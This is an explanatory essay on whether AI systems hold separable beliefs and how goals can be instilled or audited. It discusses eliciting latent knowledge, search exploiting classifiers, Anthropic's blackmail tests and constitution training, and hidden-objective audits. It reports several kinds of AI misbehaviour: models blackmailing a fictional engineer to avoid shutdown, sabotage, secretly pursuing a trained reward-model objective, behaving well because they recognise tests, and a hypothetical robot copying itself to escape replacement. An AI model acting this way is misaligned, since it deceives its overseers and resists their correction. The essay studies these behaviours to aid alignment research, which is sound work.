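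Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, without planting anything in it. He looked for groups of autoencoder features that together form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as a belief about several alternatives would, and found 13 candidates. A group could form such a shape even if each feature just responded to a different kind of text, so he tested whether position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 passed, and none of three control groups made from random features did.

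Only one of the five also did well when Levinson pushed the model's activity towards a chosen corner and checked whether the text changed to match. That candidate scored 0.42, not far above the best control group's 0.36. Its corners seemed to stand for the grammatical first, second and third person, although the second-person corner was hard to identify. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The candidates all concerned things like grammar, formality and sentence structure, which help to predict the next word but are very different from beliefs about diamonds.

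### Reading one belief at a time

Researchers can also choose a variable in advance and train a probe, a small program that tries to predict the variable from a network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists didn't include the rules or any picture of the board, but probes could predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

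A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recommend testing this by changing the activations and seeing how the output changes. They cite an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects. In a similar experiment with Othello, Li and colleagues altered a network's activations to change the colour of a square, and its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The belief about one square is therefore close to fully separable, since researchers can read and change it, and the network uses it.

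Othello squares are easy to list, but a designer would like to be able to check any statement at all. For this purpose, researchers have trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: it should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know.
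- Coherence: it should respect logic. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use: the model's behaviour should depend on it.

Early truth probes often failed the test of coherence. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", and a second direction that reverses when "not" is added. Both directions separate true from false among plain statements, so a probe trained only on those learns a mixture of the two. Training on both kinds of statement largely solves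 the problem.

Even a truth probe that met all four requirements would not show that a network stores its beliefs separately. Network A's output unit is in effect a perfect truth probe for the 16 training sentences, because it is accurate and its activity is the network's answer. Yet Network A is the standard example of a system without separable beliefs. The unit can classify any sentence as true or false, but the knowledge behind those classifications is spread over the same 73 numbers. A truth probe similarly lets a designer question a network one statement at a time, but does not find a separate part for each answer.

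### Changing one fact

Fact editing is a more direct test because it tries to change one belief in the weights, which hold a network's lasting knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced an influential method that treats certain middle layers of a language model as a kind of lookup table, in which a subject such as the Eiffel Tower retrieves facts about it. A small, calculated change to one layer's weights could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was reworded.

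It isn't obvious which beliefs a perfect edit should leave unchanged. Egan notes that if Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something. Likewise, someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would conclude that it is in Italy and that visitors to Paris can't see it from their hotels. A good edit should make these further changes and no others.

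Editing one fact in a language model can change too few of its other answers, or too many. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues found that models often gave the new answer to the edited question but did not change their answers to questions that depended on it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) describe a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Barack Obama came from, the model answered Rome.

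When an edit spreads too far, the weights that carry one fact evidently also carry others, as Ramsey and colleagues would expect. When an edit fails to spread, the model seems to store a fact and its consequences in different places, so its knowledge is in a sense more divided than a person's. In both cases, the parts an engineer can change don't match what people would ordinarily count as separate beliefs.

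In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a standard test seemed to locate a fact was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. Later work lowered estimates of how well editing works. According to *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), many earlier tests gave models parts of the correct answer while they were generating it. Without this help, edits succeeded less than 40% of the time, compared with more than 95% in earlier reports.

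### Which beliefs come apart?

The evidence for separable parts is much stronger for what a network is currently tracking than for the facts it stores permanently. The squares of an Othello board, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the states of several hidden processes all change as the network processes its input, and it has to update each without disturbing the rest. Separate directions make this easy. A fact such as the location of the Louvre rarely needs updating after training, so ordinary use doesn't require the network to be able to change it alone.

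The parts are also mostly variables and groups of related features rather than individual claims. They are clearest when the things they represent vary independently, as the five hidden processes did. Pain, fear and unhappiness don't vary independently, and nobody has shown that a network represents such states separately.

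## Can values be given to a neural network without locating its concepts?

A designer might not need a separate representation of suffering. If training can attach a network's goals to the right things, it may not matter whether anyone can say which part of the network represents those things.

### The argument from human beings

People care about things they can't observe directly, such as the happiness of a distant friend, even though no designer located the concept of friendship in their brains. Some alignment researchers take this as proof that a learning process can give an agent goals about the world without anyone solving ontology identification.

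Like AIXI's formula, the human genome is a specification that produces an agent once it has an environment. The genome can't refer to a particular dog or family, since the same child could grow up in any household. It probably sets up a way of learning and some crude rewards, for things like sweetness and company, and children come to care about whoever and whatever they live with. Their values survive changes in their world model. Children still care about animals after learning that animals consist of cells, whereas latent-diamond AIXI lost its goal when its best hypotheses no longer included atoms. People also don't simply pursue the rewards that shaped them. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed someone they loved.

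This is a good reply to the claim that an agent can't have a goal about unseen things until somebody identifies the goal's inputs. It doesn't show that agents can do without separable beliefs. A child's brain may well have a distinct representation of the family dog, and learning may attach affection to it without anyone outside having to find it.

The human case gives less reason to think a designer can choose what an agent cares about. Evolution led people to have children partly by giving them a desire for sex, but many people now satisfy that desire while using contraception. Critics compare this to an AI that runs a company for rewards tied to the company's share price and, once it is powerful enough, takes over the display that shows the price.

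In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope gives a reason to discount comparisons with evolution. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information to the next generation. Evolution could therefore shape how people learn, but it never corrected an individual's values. Developers can adjust a network many thousands of times during training, in response to what that network does.

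Another objection is that people often care little about those much weaker than themselves, such as farm animals, and an advanced AI would be much stronger than us. Defenders of the argument point to loving parents and to vegans. They also find the variation between people encouraging, because picking the most caring person out of about a thousand takes only ten successive halvings of the group, so modest selection makes a large difference. They add that the principles of bird flight led to aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can. However, engineers worked out those principles before they built the aircraft, and nobody yet has a comparably detailed account of how a child comes to care about a dog.

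A related proposal is based on how bodies seek sugar and fat. They rely on taste, which is harder to fool than sight because a picture of a cake is easier to make than a good substitute for sugar or fat. Similarly, a diamond-making robot could be rewarded through a chemical sensor for diamond, so that it would gain nothing by putting a screen showing diamonds in front of its camera. But it could keep triggering the sensor by touching the same diamond for ever, so its designers would also need a way to reward it for making more.

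### Two ways to answer questions about a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, December 2021) gives the main argument against relying on training to attach a goal to the right thing. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor model predicts what the vault's camera will show next from the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for the actions that this second model rates highest.

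Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without somehow representing the tampering, so the designers would like to ask it questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

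An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. The designers can't train the reporter on sophisticated tampering, because they wouldn't know the right answers. Instead, they let a weak AI run the vault. It may try to tamper with the camera, but too clumsily to fool anyone. People label these easy cases, and the designers hope the reporter will also be honest about hard ones.

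Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds where the diamond is and checks which of the three descriptions fits. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

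| What happens | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes, still there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| The AI covers the lens with a photograph, and people notice | No | No | No |
| The AI swaps it for a perfect fake | None | No | Yes |

Neither reporter makes errors on the labelled cases, so the labels give no reason to prefer the translator. A single mislabelled video would even favour the simulator, as with the scarf in the strawberry example. If the designers end up with the simulator, the AI still has a reason to choose plans that fool people.

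A preference for simple solutions might not help either. The translator needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's model and ours, which could grow longer as the predictor became more sophisticated, while the people to be simulated would stay the same. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers richer training data and several ways of favouring honest reporters, and argues that none of them is sufficient. It looks for a strategy that works even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if there is one plausible counterexample. The argument therefore shows only that training might produce the simulator, and the report considers it plausible that the simple approach would often work.

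The counterexample works even if the predictor's beliefs are separable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayesian networks, and the predictor's variables can be as high-level as "Is the diamond in the room?" So the predictor could have a separable, nameable belief that the diamond is gone, and the trained reporter could still ignore it. Conversely, the translator needs only a function from the predictor's state to the right answer, and that function could take in the whole state at once, like a designer who reads the household robot's snapshots. Separable beliefs would make the translation easier to write down, but they aren't necessary for it and don't guarantee that training finds it.

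### Progress since 2021

The Alignment Research Center hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, but in late 2026 there is still no general solution. Researchers have become better at reading networks, using sparse autoencoders, probes and newer tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a language model represents partway through its processing. The original lens averages the effects of small changes in the network's activity over many passages of text, including some that give very noisy results. The new version groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

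Other tools describe a network's activity in sentences. The review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes one of them as already useful for generating hypotheses, provided that researchers confirm these by other means. Needing confirmation raises the problem of the two reporters again. People can check a description when they already know what is happening in the network, but in the hard cases they might not be able to tell a true description from a plausible one.

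The Alignment Research Center now has a more general plan. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report and has come back to lead the organisation, says it wants to explain mechanistically why networks behave as they do in training. Researchers would use these explanations to predict how a network will behave in new situations, and then train it to behave better there. They can currently measure how often a language model solves random mathematics problems, but they can't calculate that rate from how the model works. Physicists and mathematicians can usually explain their surprising results eventually, and Christiano expects this to be possible for networks too.

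In the vault example, an explanation might show that the predicted video usually contains a diamond because of whatever was on the pedestal at the start. If a new plan led to a similar video for a different reason, the designers could reject it without finding the network's concept of a diamond. But they would need a way to tell an important difference in the explanation from a harmless one, such as a change in the lighting.

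Christiano gives the plan about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the researchers' work. The riskiest assumption is that finding an explanation for a behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training, and he gives that less than even odds.

Some researchers have asked whether a complete solution is possible. If a method could take correct answers to a set of easy cases and always produce a reporter that reliably answers at least one more, the designers could add the new answers to the set and repeat the process until the reporter could answer everything. But some questions depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. The same change would do no harm to a diamond. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image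 molecules wouldn't know that "Is the dog healthy?" had become a misleading question, and the reporter wouldn't learn this from factual answers about ordinary dogs.

One reply is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It can label a case unclear, and the AI can choose among plans where the answer is clearly "yes". In many situations, a diamond is plainly in the vault or plainly not, even though no person could tell which from the video. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about situations like these. The reply works for diamonds, but it is less helpful for values such as happiness, where the unclear cases may be the ones a designer most needs to decide.

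### Searching hard for a high score

Even a very accurate judge of outcomes may not be good enough, because the plans it scores highest can be ones that fool it. Suppose a trained classifier scores an AI's plans for protecting the diamond. One plan in ten really works, and these score about 0.95. One in a million fools the classifier and scores 0.99, perhaps because it shows the camera something that looks more like a safe diamond than any real one does. All other plans fail and get low scores, so the classifier is wrong about only one plan in a million.

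If the AI compares 100 random plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly find a plan that works, and there is only a 0.01% chance that it will also find one that fools the classifier. If it compares ten million, it will probably find about ten that fool the classifier, and the chance that it finds at least one is over 99.99%. Since these plans score highest, it will choose one of them. The harder search therefore almost guarantees a bad result, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

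Extra cameras and more attentive judges would make such plans rarer, but a more capable AI could search through more plans. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also objects that the owners would have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The designers could limit the search instead. If the AI chose at random from the best tenth of its ten million plans, it would be choosing from about a million, of which ten fool the classifier. The chance of a bad choice would be 1 in 100,000. But the plan it chose would usually be no better than a typical good plan. If only one plan in a thousand worked, most of its choices would fail.

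People don't usually treat their own feelings as a score to maximise. Someone's love for a dog influences which plans they think of. It doesn't make them search through every possible experience for the one that would most convince them the dog is happy. Supporters of the human argument hope that training can produce networks whose values similarly guide the search for plans, as well as rating the results.

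However, training is itself a kind of search. It makes small changes to a network and keeps those that raise its score, so it will reinforce deception if deceiving the judge earns a high score. Christiano points out that developers can penalise the bad behaviour they notice, but the network might continue to seek reward and try harder to avoid penalties. He thinks this outcome has come to look more likely in recent years.

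### Values in ordinary language

Developers of language models can also write down the values they want and train a model to follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and it plays a central part in Claude's training.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2026 version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values; care, for example,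 includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

The specification contains a proposition for each value, stated in a sentence, but the trained model may not have a matching part. Training a model to be truthful about what it knows changes a vast number of weights, and it could succeed even if no single part of the network held that instruction. A designer can still use the word "harm" to refer to harm without knowing where the network represents it, because a language model has already learned to use the word roughly as people do. How well this works depends on how closely the model's concept matches ours, and the match is imperfect even for words like "weapon".

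Written examples can narrow down what a sentence means, but only if they are well chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that nobody would dispute and that several reasons support, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Suppose an example shows a model refusing to help someone poison a neighbour. A rule against causing harm would require the refusal, but so would a rule against breaking the law or one against embarrassing OpenAI. As with the strawberries on Yudkowsky's pedestal, a model can't learn from the example which rule its designers meant, because the example fits all three.

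According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, OpenAI accepts that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and is exploring other training methods.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has tested how much the content of such training matters. In earlier experiments, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of additional training, then placed it in fictional scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so, averaged over the three behaviors. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

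| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well and discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Good advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

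The AI resists temptation in every example behind the second and third rows, so the difference between those rows comes from what else it writes. To get the better examples, the researchers told the model that produced them to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed these instructions before training. They also tried selecting examples with a learned model of human preferences, but this worked even worse than the method in the second row. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of such unfamiliar situations. So a learned preference model can give misleading judgments even without a hard search for its mistakes.

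The advice in the last row is the most interesting case because it is so unlike the test. The person asking for help faces the dilemma, and the AI only discusses it. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Such training can therefore make a model look safer without making it much safer. The advice, by contrast, also improved the results of a broader assessment.

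In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios. The improvement persisted through later training with rewards.

A model might learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. To check this, the researchers compared models trained on different mixtures of documents. Those that remembered the constitution better also tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less often, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

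In these experiments, nobody had to find the network's concept of blackmail or honesty. The results are good evidence that prose can influence a model's behaviour well beyond the examples in its training. They are weaker evidence about its goals, because a model can behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity behind that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

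Other attempts to shape behaviour broadly have had mixed results. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and its scores improved on several tests of alignment, according to a summary in *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026). But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse only in situations similar to those in the documents, and that this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason step by step. On more realistic tests, whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AIs made little difference. These are early results with another company's model and different documents, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's, but they suggest that the benefits of such documents depend heavily on the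 details.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Does understanding human values make specification easier?

Before language models, many people feared that an AI would misunderstand what people value, because human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full. Today's models can usually predict whether people would approve of an outcome. Optimists conclude that the complexity of human values is no longer the obstacle, because a designer can ask the model to judge each outcome and use the answers to define the goal.

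Pessimists reply that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. They argue that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An AI with a serious flaw in its reasoning about chemistry will make wrong predictions, and the same flaw will probably show up when it reasons about economics. But an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can be as good at both subjects as one that cares about it. On this view, the complexity of human values still matters because more complicated goals are harder to instil by any method that has to aim at them directly.

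The optimists answer that developers decide what training corrects. If half of a model's training consists of situations where it should do the right thing, training penalizes a bad preference as much as a false belief. Training can also refine the model's values step by step. Developers might first teach a model never to lie, then penalize it for telling a murderer where the victim is hiding, so that it learns when lying is acceptable.

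Training can correct only the differences that show in behaviour. Suppose an AI cares only about calculating digits of pi, and believes that it will get to calculate more of them if it makes diamonds for its designers. During training it does what an AI that cared about diamonds would do, so no correction distinguishes the two. This is the problem of the two reporters again, for goals instead of answers. The problem could get worse as the AI understands more. Christiano argues that an AI that wanted above all to be used as widely as possible would work out what its evaluators were looking for, and that each improvement in its intelligence would help it to look aligned.

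Transcripts from Anthropic's blackmail test show that a model can recognise blackmail and still choose it. In one, a model observed that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but decided that its goal was more important. A model trained on the advice examples considered the same plan, described it as manipulative and chose to accept its own shutdown. Both knew what blackmail was, so the training seems to have changed what the model did with that knowledge. This is encouraging for the optimists, but the scenario was fictional and the model's stated reasons may not have been the real ones.

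Experts disagree about how well aligned current models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most of them fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Christiano thinks modern systems aren't aligned with human intent, and he estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* considers even this too generous, arguing that most of what developers call alignment technique is ordinary training with rewards.

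The optimists are right that stating values has become easier. Designers can describe a goal in English, and a model can help them spot unclear cases and label examples. But using the model's judgements to define a goal turns them into another classifier, whose mistakes a hard search can find. And if training on good behaviour leaves a network with some other goal, developers have, in Christiano's words, only "very crude tools" for controlling how it will act in situations they haven't tested.

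## Does checking an agent's goals require reading its beliefs one by one?

If training can leave a network with a goal that nobody chose, its developers need a way to find out what that goal is. Watching the network may not be enough, because an AI that makes diamonds only so that it can go on calculating digits of pi behaves during training exactly like one that cares about diamonds. The two differ in their reasons for making diamonds. Auditors have found hidden goals, though, without anything close to a full list of a model's beliefs. They had to state what they found in a sentence, but the sentence didn't have to match any separate part of the network.

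### A log of everything the system thinks

Chalmers proposes a long-term project he calls thought logging, recording an AI system's attitudes to propositions as they change. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

The project resembles a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. He asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given every physical fact about him. Nobody can do this for a real person, because nobody has all the facts about a person's brain. Researchers do have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network, since they can record every weight and activation, but they don't have a complete theory for inferring the network's attitudes from those facts.

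Most existing theories of representation rely on one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, an internal state represents whatever it correlates with, so a unit that responds mainly to cats represents cats. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. If strengthening the unit makes the system look for cats, that is evidence that the unit represents cats. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle handles those better, though it often allows several interpretations.

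Under the use principle, a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. An auditor therefore has to work out beliefs and goals together. Chalmers suggests that an ideal log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it. Such a log would show whether Alice went to her office to send e-mail or to see her assistant. It would also show that the AI makes diamonds in order to calculate digits of pi, because the first goal would depend on the second.

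A complete log is probably impossible, because any belief, such as the belief that there are eight planets, arguably brings endless others with it. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes, or only the most important ones, or letting the auditor search for attitudes that meet some criterion.

### Goals that never become active

People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional attitude, and they call an attitude that is active at the time occurrent. A log of only an agent's occurrent attitudes would be short, but it could miss the goals that matter most.

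Suppose the household robot would copy its software onto its owner's phone if it learned that the owner planned to replace the robot. If nobody mentions a replacement for ten years, the goal never becomes active in that time, and even a flawless record of the robot's active thoughts would not show it. To find the goal, an auditor would have to examine the robot's weights or stage the situation that triggers it.

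Critics object that Chalmers's idea of a dispositional attitude ignores how much computation it takes to make the attitude active. For example, a system might store a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes, and know the rules of arithmetic. Its knowledge determines what the primes are, but working them out might take longer than the system will ever run. An auditor who asks whether the system can open a lock that needs those primes should get the answer "no". The critics are right that a useful log would have to distinguish what a system can recall at once from what merely follows from what it knows.

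### What existing methods can record

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a network stores a fact. Researchers give a language model the start of a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, then scramble the activity produced by the tower's name until the model no longer answers "Paris". They restore the original activity in one place at a time and note where this brings the answer back. Each search covers only one fact. The results can also be fragile. Chalmers cites work in which researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the model did not name the tower when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome.

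Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, using examples where they already know whether it is true. In 2024, Feng and colleagues partly overcame this by training one probe to find people's names in a model's activity, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together the probes could produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". With 50 names and 20 countries, the three probes would cover 1,000 propositions, but all would be about where someone lives.

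Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance. The largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time, so one could record the active ones at every word. The record would contain concepts such as "Australia" and "hot" but usually not the claim that Australia is hot. Some features may not be concepts at all. One responded when the model was being sycophantic, and a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

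Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of the sentences they write state goals. But this text can omit or misstate the model's real reasons, and it may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

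Goals are a weak point for most of these methods. Researchers can train a probe for the colour of an Othello square because they know the colour. To train a probe for a goal in the same way, they would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew.

### Are propositions the natural unit?

Some critics accept that networks can represent propositions but see no reason to think that networks are organised around them. They say it would be a lucky coincidence if a network naturally divided into propositions.

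One reply is that people describe what they know in statements, so an auditor needs statements. The critics answer that much of human thought isn't propositional either. Someone who imagines a picnic table could report "I am imagining a picnic table", but the report leaves out most of the mental image.

Chalmers thinks a system can have attitudes to propositions even if its architecture isn't built around them. He accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than a description of its beliefs and goals. But the algorithm may be too complicated for a person to follow, and an account of its steps might not explain why the system acted. Others object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. He replies that auditors can use a broader notion of belief and desire that doesn't require a mind.

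The critics' point is a reason not to look for a separate part behind every entry in the log, but it isn't a reason to reject the log. A doctor can correctly report that a patient has a fever, even though no organ contains the fever and the thermometer measures a state of the whole body. Similarly, an auditor could correctly report that a network aims to please its evaluators, even if that goal depends on millions of weights that also do other things.

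### Is there one right log?

A deeper objection is that the log may have no single correct set of entries. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, bases this objection on an old argument by the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. If an agent has a belief when the interpretation that makes best sense of the agent includes that belief, then several incompatible interpretations might fit equally well. The log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that defenders of thought logging must either reject this view of belief or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

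In the example from Jeffrey's decision theory, two different combinations of beliefs and values produced the same ranking of possible arrival times for a parcel, but the auditor saw only the agent's preferences. An auditor who could also look inside the agent might find a state that correlated with late parcels and measure its strength, which could rule out one of the two descriptions. This is why Chalmers prefers Lewis's version of the problem, which allows evidence about internal mechanisms, to Davidson's, which allows only evidence about behaviour.

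Evidence from inside an agent doesn't always settle what its goals are. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on whenever its needle is below 70, but a cold draught keeps the needle five degrees below the room's true temperature, so the room settles at 75 degrees. One interpretation is that the thermostat aims at 70 degrees and wrongly represents the room as being at 70. Another is that the needle position marked "70" now represents 75, because that is the temperature it goes with, so the thermostat aims at 75 and represents the room's temperature correctly. The first interpretation is right if what a state represents depends on what it correlated with when the manufacturer calibrated the thermostat, and the second is right if it depends on what the state correlates with now.

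An engineer who understands the mechanism can predict, without choosing between these attributions, that the room will settle at 70 degrees if someone blocks the draught. An auditor who had only the entry "Goal: the room is at 75 degrees" would expect it to stay at 75. Indeterminacy is therefore most dangerous when the log is the auditor's only evidence. Chalmers also proposes recording the mechanism behind each attitude, which would help for the same reason.

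Some systems may also lack a definite belief. If a model's answers to a question change with the wording, Chalmers suggests treating the model like a person who half believes something, or believes it only in certain settings. A log could record the settings along with the answers, which would be more useful to an auditor than a single verdict that held for only one wording.

### Finding a hidden objective

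In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could discover a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a version of Claude. The training had two main stages. In the first, the model read invented documents about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models had 52 strange preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. In the second stage, the researchers rewarded the model for satisfying most of these preferences. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

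The finished model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. It also satisfied some preferences that it had only read about and the researchers had never rewarded. So it seemed to have learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, not just a collection of habits.

Four teams that knew nothing about the training then had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. In a follow-up study, the researchers found that the model would list the judges' supposed preferences if it had to write the user's side of a conversation, which its training in secrecy had not covered.

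None of the teams needed a full list of the model's beliefs, and such a list would not have been enough. The model learned in the first stage that reward models like chocolate, but it acquired the goal of acting on that information only in the second. An auditor who read the belief in its weights could not have told from that alone which stage the model had reached. The belief was still a valuable clue to which behaviour the auditor should test.

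The exercise was easier than a real audit in some ways. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained the documents that had shaped the goal. A goal that arose by accident might have no such documents behind it.

Auditors also have to explain misbehaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's interpretability team has investigated incidents in which Claude took unwanted actions, including one during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted, or on which features of its situation drove its decision. An auditor can look for those features without listing the model's beliefs, by changing one feature of the situation at a time and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

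### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers still have to interpret what a sparse autoencoder produces, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that writes ordinary prose instead. It consists of two further language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a short description. The second, which uses only the early and middle layers, sees the description but not h, and tries to reconstruct h from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

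1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 before this training, and the finished versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not measure whether the description is true. The two models could in principle score well by using a private code. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers trained the models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the first model if its writing changed too much. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because Opus 4.5 had to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. The style is therefore not evidence that the network thinks in sentences.

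The descriptions also contain false details. For example, when a passage mentioned a dynasty, the tool might name a king who did not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims which recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Training can leave a false detail in place because a king's name may help the second model reconstruct activity about his dynasty. But in an audit, a false detail might turn "the user wants to avoid poison" into "the user wants to buy poison".

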